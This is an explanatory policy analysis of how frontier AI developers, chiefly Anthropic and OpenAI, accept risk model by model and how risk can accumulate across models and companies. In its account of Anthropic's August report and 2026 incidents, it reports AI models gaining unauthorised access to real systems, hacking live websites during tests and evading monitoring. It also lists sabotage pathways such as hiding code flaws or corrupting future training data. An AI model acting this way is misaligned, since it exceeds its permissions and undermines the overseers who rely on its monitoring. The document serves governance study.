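# Per-model risk acceptance in frontier AI policy and the problem of cumulative risk

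## Accepting risk one model at a time, and how risk can add up

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest members of OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude series. The abilities that make them useful to a chemist or a programmer may also help someone acquire a biological weapon or break into a power grid's control systems, and some researchers fear that developers could lose control of a future model. No safeguard removes these dangers completely, so before a model goes into use, someone has to decide that the remaining risk is low enough to proceed. Risk managers call this decision risk acceptance and the stated standard behind it an acceptance criterion.

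AI policy usually relies on per-model risk acceptance, in which a developer tests a new model, adds protections, decides the remaining risk is acceptable and releases it, then does the same for the next model some months later. This approach doesn't address cumulative risk, which is the chance of at least one catastrophe across all models, developers and years. Many individually acceptable risks can add up to a total that nobody would accept.

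The practice is new. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include both companies. Safety frameworks are company documents that set out when a model needs stronger protection or should not be released. The European Union has since added a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and California, New York and Illinois have their own laws.

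### From an estimate to a decision

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses the way older industries accept risk as its standard for AI. In those industries, the organisation first sets its acceptance criterion. It then identifies how harm could occur, estimates the likelihood and severity of each possibility, and compares the result with the criterion. If the risk is too high, engineers add safeguards and the assessors repeat the process as often as needed. If the risk still cannot be reduced enough, the product stays off the market. Risk managers call the risk before safeguards inherent risk and the risk after them residual risk, and they base their decision on the residual risk.

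Aviation and nuclear power already have criteria of this kind, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses both as precedents. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those two levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

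Neither limit caps the total risk, since airlines can fly more and utilities can build more plants. But each limit is set per unit of exposure, so the total is easy to calculate by multiplying the rate by the exposure, such as hours flown. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, convert the aviation figure into one catastrophic event per 114,155 plane-years. They stress that the Federal Aviation Administration sets the figure, not the airlines or manufacturers. One public body is responsible for a single limit across the industry. When Campos and colleagues wrote, no AI developer had explicitly set a limit of this kind even for itself.

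### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most AI developers set the criterion for accepting risk as a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. For instance, a company might decide that once a model can guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen, it will release the model only with filters on biological questions and tighter security around the model's files. Risk thresholds, which are rarely used in AI, state the limit directly as a probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues sketch one for cybercrime, under which an AI system must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

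Capability thresholds and risk thresholds can work together. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must maintain a particular level of security, because experts expect that level to keep the risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1% a year for a model with that score. The 60% is the capability threshold and the 1% is the risk threshold. Linking them requires a risk model, which sets out the steps from the capability to the harm and assigns each a probability. Experts have to estimate most of these probabilities because AI has so little accident history.

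Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. Such thresholds concern the harm itself, whereas a capability may turn out to be harmless in practice. They also put different dangers on one scale, which helps a company notice if it is tolerating far more risk from hacking than from biology. And setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting whatever risk estimate it gets.

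The main argument against risk thresholds is that risk estimates are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, nobody understands well why AI systems fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know the models, and governments, which know the would-be attackers. A company that must keep its estimated risk below a threshold also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise developers to define risk thresholds and use them to set capability thresholds, but to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds for now. In the longer run, they consider regulators the most legitimate choice to decide how much risk is too much.

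Practice has followed the last part of this advice much more than the first. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies committed to setting out thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define using capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers still relied mainly on capability thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically test first whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and, if so, whether the safeguards make it acceptable to deploy. The developer accepts the residual risk at the second test, which the companies the Forum surveyed framed in words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriately", without a figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded assessment, gave OpenAI's framework of the time 16% for setting a risk tolerance, because the framework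 only implied one when it described the outcomes its highest threshold is meant to prevent.

For a single release, relying on capability tests is defensible, because a poor estimate of the chance of catastrophe may be a worse guide than a good test of ability. These tests are much less help in judging the total risk across releases, since pass-or-fail results can't be added up. If a developer has passed ten models in a row, an outsider can't tell whether together they carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster or a one-in-twenty chance, because the developer never had to write down a risk estimate for each model.

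### Absolute and marginal risk

A risk estimate can measure absolute risk, which is the whole risk of harm, or marginal risk, which is the part a model adds relative to a comparison case, called the baseline. As an invented example, suppose a country faces a 2% chance each year of a crippling cyberattack on its power grid, and the chance rises to 2.5% once a certain AI model is available. The absolute risk is then 2.5%, and the model's marginal risk is half a percentage point.

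Marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Catastrophes are too rare to give firm absolute probabilities, but a comparison can still be meaningful when the absolute level is uncertain. Using marginal risk also avoids holding developers responsible for dangers that already existed. Koessler and colleagues favour it wherever AI worsens an existing danger such as cybercrime, provided the increase is measured in actual harm rather than as a percentage, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

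*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in a world without language models, largely from historical frequencies, and then estimates how much the models add. It makes an exception for scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system, because AI itself creates that danger and there is no earlier risk to use as a baseline.

How much risk a model appears to add therefore depends on the baseline. Williams and colleagues list several in use or under discussion: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date such as 2023, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. In the grid example, the model adds half a point compared with a world without AI, but it may appear to add nothing compared with a rival's model that already helps attackers as much. A baseline that moves with every release can also hide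 a steady rise in risk.

### Three ways to miss the total

The most obvious gap in per-model acceptance is that risk can build up across successive models. If a developer compares each model only with the one before, it could accept five increases of half a percentage point without ever considering that the risk to the grid had risen from 2% to 4.5%. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and acknowledges that several models can produce it together while each stays under its own limit. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same outcome, in which every model looks incrementally safe but the total risk becomes unacceptable. A fixed baseline would show the total increase, but a developer could still judge a new model strictly and leave out the older ones that customers continue to use.

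A second gap lies between developers. Each company assesses its own releases, but the public bears the risk of all of them. Williams and colleagues give the simplest case, in which one risky model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event and a second such model could double it. They add that this sum might be too low, because escaped models might exchange code or strategies, and an attacker might combine two models with complementary strengths. The sum would be too high in other cases. For example, a terrorist group that already has everything it needs from one model gains little from a second, though this assumes the group knows about the first model and can easily switch to it.

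A risk judgement made on release day can go out of date. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for estimating AI risk continually, defines risk as the expected harm over a stated time horizon and treats it as changing with computing resources and conditions of use, even for the same model. The horizon may also be too short from the start. Koessler and colleagues note that twelve months would fit the business cycle, but that developing a biological weapon may take several years and so would fall outside that period. The difficulty is greatest for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm may follow, partly because other people can later retrain the model and weaken its protections.

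Ordinary risk management can deal with cumulative risk. US rocket launch regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is about the sum of the earlier limits. Koessler and colleagues conclude more generally that a limit should be stricter when it applies to fewer scenarios or a shorter period, because it then covers a smaller share of the overall risk. The same reasoning seems to apply to a limit that covers one model out of many, or one company out of several.

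Ziosi and colleagues found that, even for a single model, safety frameworks tend to accept each risk, such as biological or cyber risk, separately and often lack explicit criteria for the combined risk. They list tracking cumulative risk across the industry as an unsolved problem. Campos and colleagues come closer to addressing total risk by defining risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI. They liken it to a budget that developers may spend on different capabilities, but the comparison leaves unclear whether developers share one budget or each have their own. With three developers, separate budgets would allow roughly three times the risk.

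### A worked example

Suppose three developers each release three models a year for five years, making 45 releases in total. Suppose also that the developers accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from each model over its whole time in use.

If the risks are independent, the chance that any one release causes no catastrophe is 0.999, and the chance that none of them does is 0.999 multiplied by itself 45 times, or about 0.956. The cumulative risk is the remainder:

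1 − 0.999^45 ≈ 0.044, or about 4.4%

That is roughly 1 in 23, from decisions that each accepted 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose instead that the safety of all 45 releases depends on the same method of safety training. There is a 99.9% chance that the method works and no model causes a catastrophe, and a 0.1% chance that it has a hidden flaw that makes every model catastrophic. The first release then carries all of the risk and the other 44 add none, so the cumulative risk stays at 0.1%. A flaw or mistaken assumption common to several models is a shared cause.

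| Releases counted | Number | Total if independent | Total if one shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One developer, one year | 3 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Three developers, one year | 9 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| One developer, five years | 15 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Three developers, five years | 45 | 4.4% | 0.1% |

These figures are illustrative and do not estimate the danger of any real model. Few developers state a probability that could replace the 0.1%. Real models share some causes of risk but not others, so the true figure lies between the two bounds, depending on how correlated their risks are. The lower bound is also less reassuring than it looks, because a flaw shared by all 45 models could cause damage in many places at once.

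The files would look identical in both cases: 45 separate decisions, each recording an acceptable 0.1%. Nobody could tell from them whether the world had taken on a risk of 0.1% or of 4.4%. Whether a safety framework, a code or a law does any better depends on the answers to four questions:

1. What is judged: one model, everything a developer has released, or the models of all developers together?
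2. Over what period does the judgement hold, and does anyone revisit it while the model remains in use?
3. Against which baseline does the developer measure the risk, if it uses one at all?
4. Who sees the total?

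## Anthropic's move from model thresholds to reports covering all its models

Anthropic originally accepted risk one model at a time under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. Since February 2026 it has also published a periodic Risk Report on all its models together. Version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite, introduced the report. Four smaller revisions have followed, and the newest, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

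The rewritten policy required Anthropic to look at more models at once, but it included no method for adding up their risks and no limit on the total.

### Version 2.2: each model against a threshold

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, the company first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through its full assessment. A model met this standard if its scores in risky areas showed a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms), or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Otherwise Anthropic did not need to test further.

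This rule could catch a series of small steps. Suppose Anthropic fully assessed a model and then released three more, each with 1.7 times the effective compute of the one before. No single step would come near a factor of four, but the third new model would have 4.9 times the effective compute of the fully assessed one, so it would have triggered another full assessment. Version 2.2 therefore tracked cumulative increases in capability across models, but not cumulative risk.

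In the full assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold. It mapped the ways an attacker might use the model, ran tests, tried to get the best performance from a version without safety training, and forecast how far the results might improve before the next round of testing. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic.

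If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. For the weapons threshold, that meant applying AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and stop most attackers from stealing the model's files. If Anthropic could not apply them immediately, it had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model from use or delete the files, and pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

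These were demanding promises, but they concerned one model at a time. Anthropic chose the safeguards for each threshold to bring "risk from a model with such capabilities to acceptable levels", so every later model with the same abilities would pass with the same safeguards. Anthropic had to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, but this meant checking whether they were still suitable. The yearly review did not require an estimate of the combined risk from all the approved models.

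The thresholds were also becoming hard to apply. In its online log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) wrote on 10 February 2026 that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore published a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

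### What goes into a Risk Report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic also publishes a system card with each new model, describing the model's abilities and safety tests.

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), requires each report to cover every model that is publicly available on a date the company chooses, no more than 30 days before publication. The reports therefore include older models that customers still use.

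The rule for models that Anthropic uses only internally is narrower. The report must cover such a model if Anthropic has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier Risk Report. Only two kinds of risk count: an AI system undermining important work that people have entrusted to it, and the automation of research and development. The report must always cover an internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy. Otherwise, Anthropic can leave out an internal model that is only slightly riskier than those in the last report.

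For each threat, Anthropic sets out its evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour, describes its safeguards and judges the absolute risk that remains. It must also assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The policy devotes one sentence to the overall assessment and prescribes no method for it, so Anthropic could combine the threats and models in any way it likes or give only a general impression.

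Elsewhere in the policy, the individual model is still the basic unit. Anthropic commits to carrying out the assessments for each covered model, and expects to treat similar models as a group "to avoid redundancy". Grouping is a sensible way to keep a long document readable, but if Anthropic groups five similar models and rates the group "low", a reader can't tell whether the rating describes the risk from one typical model or from all five together.

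The policy also requires each report to describe notable changes in safeguards since the previous one and what they mean for the overall level of risk. In each report, Anthropic must reconsider decisions it made between reports to start using models internally, in light of anything it has learned since. This is an improvement on a judgement made once at release. However, the policy does not state the period over which a risk is supposed to be low, so "low" could refer to the months before the next report or to the next twenty years.

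The new policy also sets no upper limit on risk. It replaces the old standard, that safeguards should keep risk acceptable, with a comparison of risks and benefits, so Anthropic can accept a higher risk if it also sees higher benefits.

Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose, has a more limited role. Anthropic must analyse it if the industry-wide absolute risk from systems like its own is high and the company relies partly on low marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must then compare itself with competitors, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk is a major part of the justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a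 significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is low.

The policy suggests a fixed baseline for one threat, novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace scarce human experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what it means by "otherwise".

### Who reviews the reports

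Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report. At least 200 employees receive the full text. The company says it is working towards regular public reviews by outside experts, who would see a nearly complete version and comment on the strength of the reasoning and the overall level of risk. These reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

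So far, Anthropic must commission an outside review in only two cases. The first is when the Trust requests one, which it has been able to do since April 2026. The second is when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusion. A model is "highly capable" if it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research, which is roughly the point at which AI systems could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or are dramatically speeding up AI progress.

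Anthropic has had trouble defining that second condition. Under version 3.4, progress must reach double the expected rate. If AI tools made research much faster but other factors slowed it by as much, the threshold would not be crossed, because Anthropic reasons that the trend might then continue instead of accelerating. This is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it also means that AI systems could take over a growing share of AI research for years without triggering the compulsory review.

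### When a more capable model appears between reports

AI companies release models more often than every six months, so Anthropic needs a rule for models that arrive between reports. Under version 3.4, it must publish an analysis of any new public model that is significantly more capable than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. It must do the same for an internal model within 30 days of concluding that the model poses significantly greater risks than those models. In April 2026, for example, the company published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model much more capable than Opus 4.6. It rated the risk "very low", but higher than for earlier models.

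The comparison has become less strict. Version 3.0 compared a new public model with those in the most recent Risk Report, so the baseline stayed fixed until the next report. Version 3.4 compares the new model with all models that Anthropic has analysed publicly, including in system cards. Since a system card accompanies each release, the baseline can now change with every release.

Suppose Anthropic releases four models after a Risk Report, each a modest improvement on the last. Under the February rule, the fourth might have needed its own analysis because it was far enough beyond the models in the report. The July rule lets Anthropic compare it with the third and conclude that little has changed. Version 2.2 handled this case better because small gains added up until they triggered a full assessment.

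This gap lasts only until the next Risk Report, which must cover all public models regardless of how they compare. But a model that was not "significantly more capable" than its predecessor could still be in public use for about seven months before a Risk Report covered it. If it came out the day after one report's coverage date, up to 30 days could pass before that report appeared and another six months before the next one. Until then, the model's system card would be the only published analysis.

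### The February report

The first report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February. Anthropic described it as an assessment of its activities as a whole and said that it had considered all its models, including those it runs only internally. It reached the following conclusions:

| Threat | Models at the centre of the analysis | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model | Opus 4.6, with shorter analysis of others | Very low but not negligible |
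| Automated research and development | Opus 4.6 | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4 | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Opus 4.6 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic mostly judged each threat by its most capable model and then discussed the others more briefly. For known types of weapons, it used both the most capable model with ASL-3 safeguards and the most capable one with the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. The company-wide rating was therefore mainly a rating of the riskiest model. Anthropic doesn't add the four threats together in the report's summary either. It concludes that the risk from each is low and that its development and deployment "to date" pass a cost-benefit test for society. Anthropic says on its policy page that Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but it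 gives these ratings in words rather than numbers.

How much risk the riskiest-model approach misses depends on the threat. Ten models that can't automate research pose about the same danger on that front as one, so assessing the most capable is enough. The number of models matters more for weapons, because an attacker who can't get past one model's safeguards can try another and needs to succeed only once. For sabotage, much depends on whether the models share flaws. If they don't, assessing only the riskiest model understates the total risk.

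Anthropic considers some ways one model could endanger the next. Its list of sabotage pathways includes a model hiding weaknesses in code to help future misaligned models, or corrupting future models' training data. Testing each model in isolation could easily miss both. Anthropic also uses the similarity between Opus 4.6 and its predecessors as evidence that the new model is unlikely to have hidden dangerous goals. This seems fair as far as it goes, but if the older models had a flaw that nobody noticed, the similarity means Opus 4.6 may well have it too.

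The February report measures marginal risk against other developers' systems. It defines absolute risk as how high the risk would be across the industry if every AI developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This definition stops a company from excusing itself on the grounds that it is only one of several, but it doesn't give the actual total. Other developers may have weaker safeguards than Anthropic, in which case the real risk would be higher.

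METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models' abilities, reviewed the report's section on automated research with access to some non-public material. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very low. It found significant problems with the rigour of the overall argument, and repeated this verdict in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR did not claim that the risk was high, but when a company infers the safety of all its models from the most capable one, a weak argument about that model also weakens the conclusion about the others.

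### The August report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July. It raised its rating for the sabotage threat, which it now calls misalignment in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that the company attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents and was not slowing its development broadly.

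The most detailed outside account comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He describes an argument that starts from a definition of risk as a total: all the catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned computations after safeguards have done their work. Anthropic divides this total into three parts. The first is misalignment that it already knows about. The others are unknown misalignment that would show up across a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular circumstances. Each part has the same form:

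expected harm = probability that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The risk is the sum of the three. In principle this adds up risk across models, since every computation by every model belongs somewhere in the sum. Mowshowitz agrees that the formula is true by definition but doesn't know how anyone would calculate it or what use it would be. Anthropic argues without numbers that each part is small, partly because current models seem to be bad at hiding what they are doing, and that safeguards would probably catch most of what remains. Taken at face value, these arguments support a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of them.

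Mowshowitz thinks "low" is the right rating, but he finds several of the arguments for it weak. One relies on Anthropic's monitoring of its models, but he points out that in one set of tests the models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. He also objects that the misalignment analysis covers only existing models, and would like Anthropic to project the risk from future models too.

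The existing models include two that Anthropic uses only internally. The more capable one, Model 2, scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, the strongest model the company had released. Under a policy that covered only public releases, Anthropic might never have mentioned Model 2. The Risk Report covered it and, according to Mowshowitz, revealed a good deal more that Anthropic had no obligation to disclose. He had doubted the value of these reports and now admits he was wrong.

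The August report also corrected a mistake. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations with contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic therefore downgraded a verdict from February, when the filters were still off for those conversations. Because several models depended on the same filters, the gap was a shared cause of risk that a test of any one model's abilities would not have revealed. It came out only because Anthropic had to revisit its earlier conclusions.

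### From "very low" to "low"

The ratings for misalignment over the course of 2026 offer a test of whether Anthropic's policy responds when risk rises from model to model:

| Month | Document | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Risk Report | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Alignment Risk Update | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
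| June | System card | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
| July | System card | Opus 5 | Very low |
| August | Risk Report | Models in use on 15 July, including Model 2 | Low |
| September | System card | Opus 5.5 | Low |

The summary of the June card first gave the risk as "low". Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the main text.

Anthropic's reasons for its August rating suggest that the change between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 was due to recent security incidents rather than to the newer model being more dangerous. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recalls that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet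 during one of the institute's tests. The Opus 5 card appeared shortly before these disclosures and the Opus 5.5 card well after them. In another September card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers to the August report and again cites "increased uncertainty" following the incidents.

So the rating seems to have gone up because Anthropic trusted its evidence less, not because it added the models' risks together. This is a reasonable way to treat a shared cause. If Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch misbehavior by several models, Anthropic should be less confident about any other model it monitors the same way.

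The April entry raises a more serious concern about verbal ratings. Anthropic believed Mythos Preview was riskier than its earlier models, yet the rating remained "very low". If "very low" covered any risk below 0.1% (an invented figure), the risk could rise from 0.02% to 0.09% without changing the rating. Someone who follows only the ratings could miss several such increases.

Version 3.4 also has no rule for what should happen when a rating rises. The extra analysis of competitors and benefits starts only if the industry-wide risk is "high" and Anthropic relies on a marginal argument. Compulsory outside review depends on the automated research threshold and the extent of the redactions. The policy calls for a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes to Anthropic's safeguards don't significantly increase risk, but this provision doesn't cover more capable models. A move from "very low"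 to "low" triggers none of these provisions. The Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but, according to Mowshowitz, had not done so.

Anthropic did react to the incidents themselves. It announced in the same post that by the end of August it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training tasks for several weeks. It also has no plans to release Model 2, although Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons for this, including that the model may simply be specialised for internal work. Anthropic chose to take these steps. Since version 3.1, its policy has stated explicitly that it may pause whenever it sees fit, but outsiders can't know in advance what level of risk would make it do so.

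### Why Anthropic separated its own commitments from its advice to the industry

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3 dropped this as a general commitment. It now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what the company believes every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own, though an appendix makes a few commitments that depend on what its competitors are doing.

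Anthropic justifies the split by arguing that society's safety depends on the cumulative risk from all developers, and that one company controls only part of it. If a careful developer paused while its rivals continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it rewrote the policy, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

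The difference between the two lists is clearest for automated AI research. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical development work, use AI to search those logs for problems, test its models for misalignment, and publish the results. The industry-wide recommendation is much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that using its products or stealing its models would not make even a team backed by a leading state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover the developer's own staff, including the chief executive.

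The recommendations are broader than the old thresholds. A developer's argument has to cover its products, and Anthropic notes that one analysis could cover a whole category of models instead of each release. Anthropic would like third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. But each developer would still argue only about its own systems, so no argument would cover the combined risk from different developers.

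Critics have focused on how easily Anthropic can change its rules. Mowshowitz recalls that these policies were originally meant as advance promises to take certain actions if a model reached a certain level. He expects Anthropic or any other leading developer would rewrite a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model technically crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. He thinks companies should sometimes be able to relax their rules, because otherwise they would be afraid to write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a decision is pending, and wants companies to accept some disadvantage from keeping commitments that have come to seem pointless.

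Anthropic's argument is strong against a fixed limit that binds only one company. A ceiling on the combined risk of its own models would work much like the old promise to pause, and a rival with weaker safeguards could take its place at the frontier. The argument is a much weaker reason not to estimate that combined risk and publish the result. An estimate would not oblige Anthropic to pause, and the company already collects evidence on every public model and defines risk as a sum. The larger obstacle is that the estimate would require a probability for each threat, a stated period, and some idea of how correlated its models' failures would be.

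## Thresholds at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still mainly judge each new model against thresholds, as Anthropic did before 2026. Their newest published frameworks appear to be OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and a framework that xAI (2026) issued in June. The companies describe acceptable risk in different ways:

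| Company | Newest version | What counts as acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Risks "reduced to manageable levels", as the company described its reviews in 2025 |
| Meta | Version 2, April 2026 | Remaining risk is "moderate or lower" |
| xAI | June 2026 | In the August 2025 version, a benchmark score below a set limit |

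None of these descriptions includes a probability of harm. OpenAI's criterion has been tested hardest, because in September 2026 the company released a model that had reached the highest level in its framework.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks three areas of capability in which a model could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

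| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack |
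| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI must protect a High model against theft and, for biological and cyber capabilities, add safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI had not decided on those safeguards when it wrote the framework, so it committed to halting further development of such a model until it had specified them.

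Some thresholds have a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, and its help with AI research to the company's own pace of research in 2024. This guards against risk creep, but a model line can cross each threshold only once. A second or third High model doesn't change the classification, although it gives attackers another model to try.

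OpenAI's framework also tracks a capability only if the resulting harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A danger that built up through hundreds of smaller incidents would probably fall outside the framework, though OpenAI says its other safety measures address many lesser harms.

### What "sufficiently" means, and who decides

OpenAI first runs automated tests and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, the company writes a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen and the protections against each, gives evidence that the protections work, and assesses the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

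OpenAI gives examples of useful evidence, such as how much effort testers need to get past a safeguard and how quickly the company fixes a known weakness. It also plans to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but it does not say how confident the group must be that the safeguards together will prevent a catastrophe. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that without a stated level of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

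The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks", and may do so without the group's participation. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The preparedness team does the underlying work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July, but the company says the team remains.

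OpenAI judges deployments, a somewhat broader category than models. Its framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, as well as powerful agents that only its staff use. It also covers major changes to an existing model's conditions of use, such as publishing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it. OpenAI must also review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are failing.

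OpenAI's framework does not require it to add one deployment's risk to another's. When the advisory group judges a deployment, it considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold, but the list of evidence does not mention OpenAI's own earlier models. The phrase "overall risk of severe harm" appears only in a clause about relaxing safeguards after a rival's release. OpenAI also expects to reuse most safeguards from one deployment to the next. Reuse saves work and may improve the safeguards, but a single flaw could then expose several models at once.

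The framework does recognise one shared cause of this kind. OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could get past the company's monitoring and isolation, which would compromise OpenAI's ability to manage "all other risks". It therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses a model rated High for cyber capability internally on a large scale.

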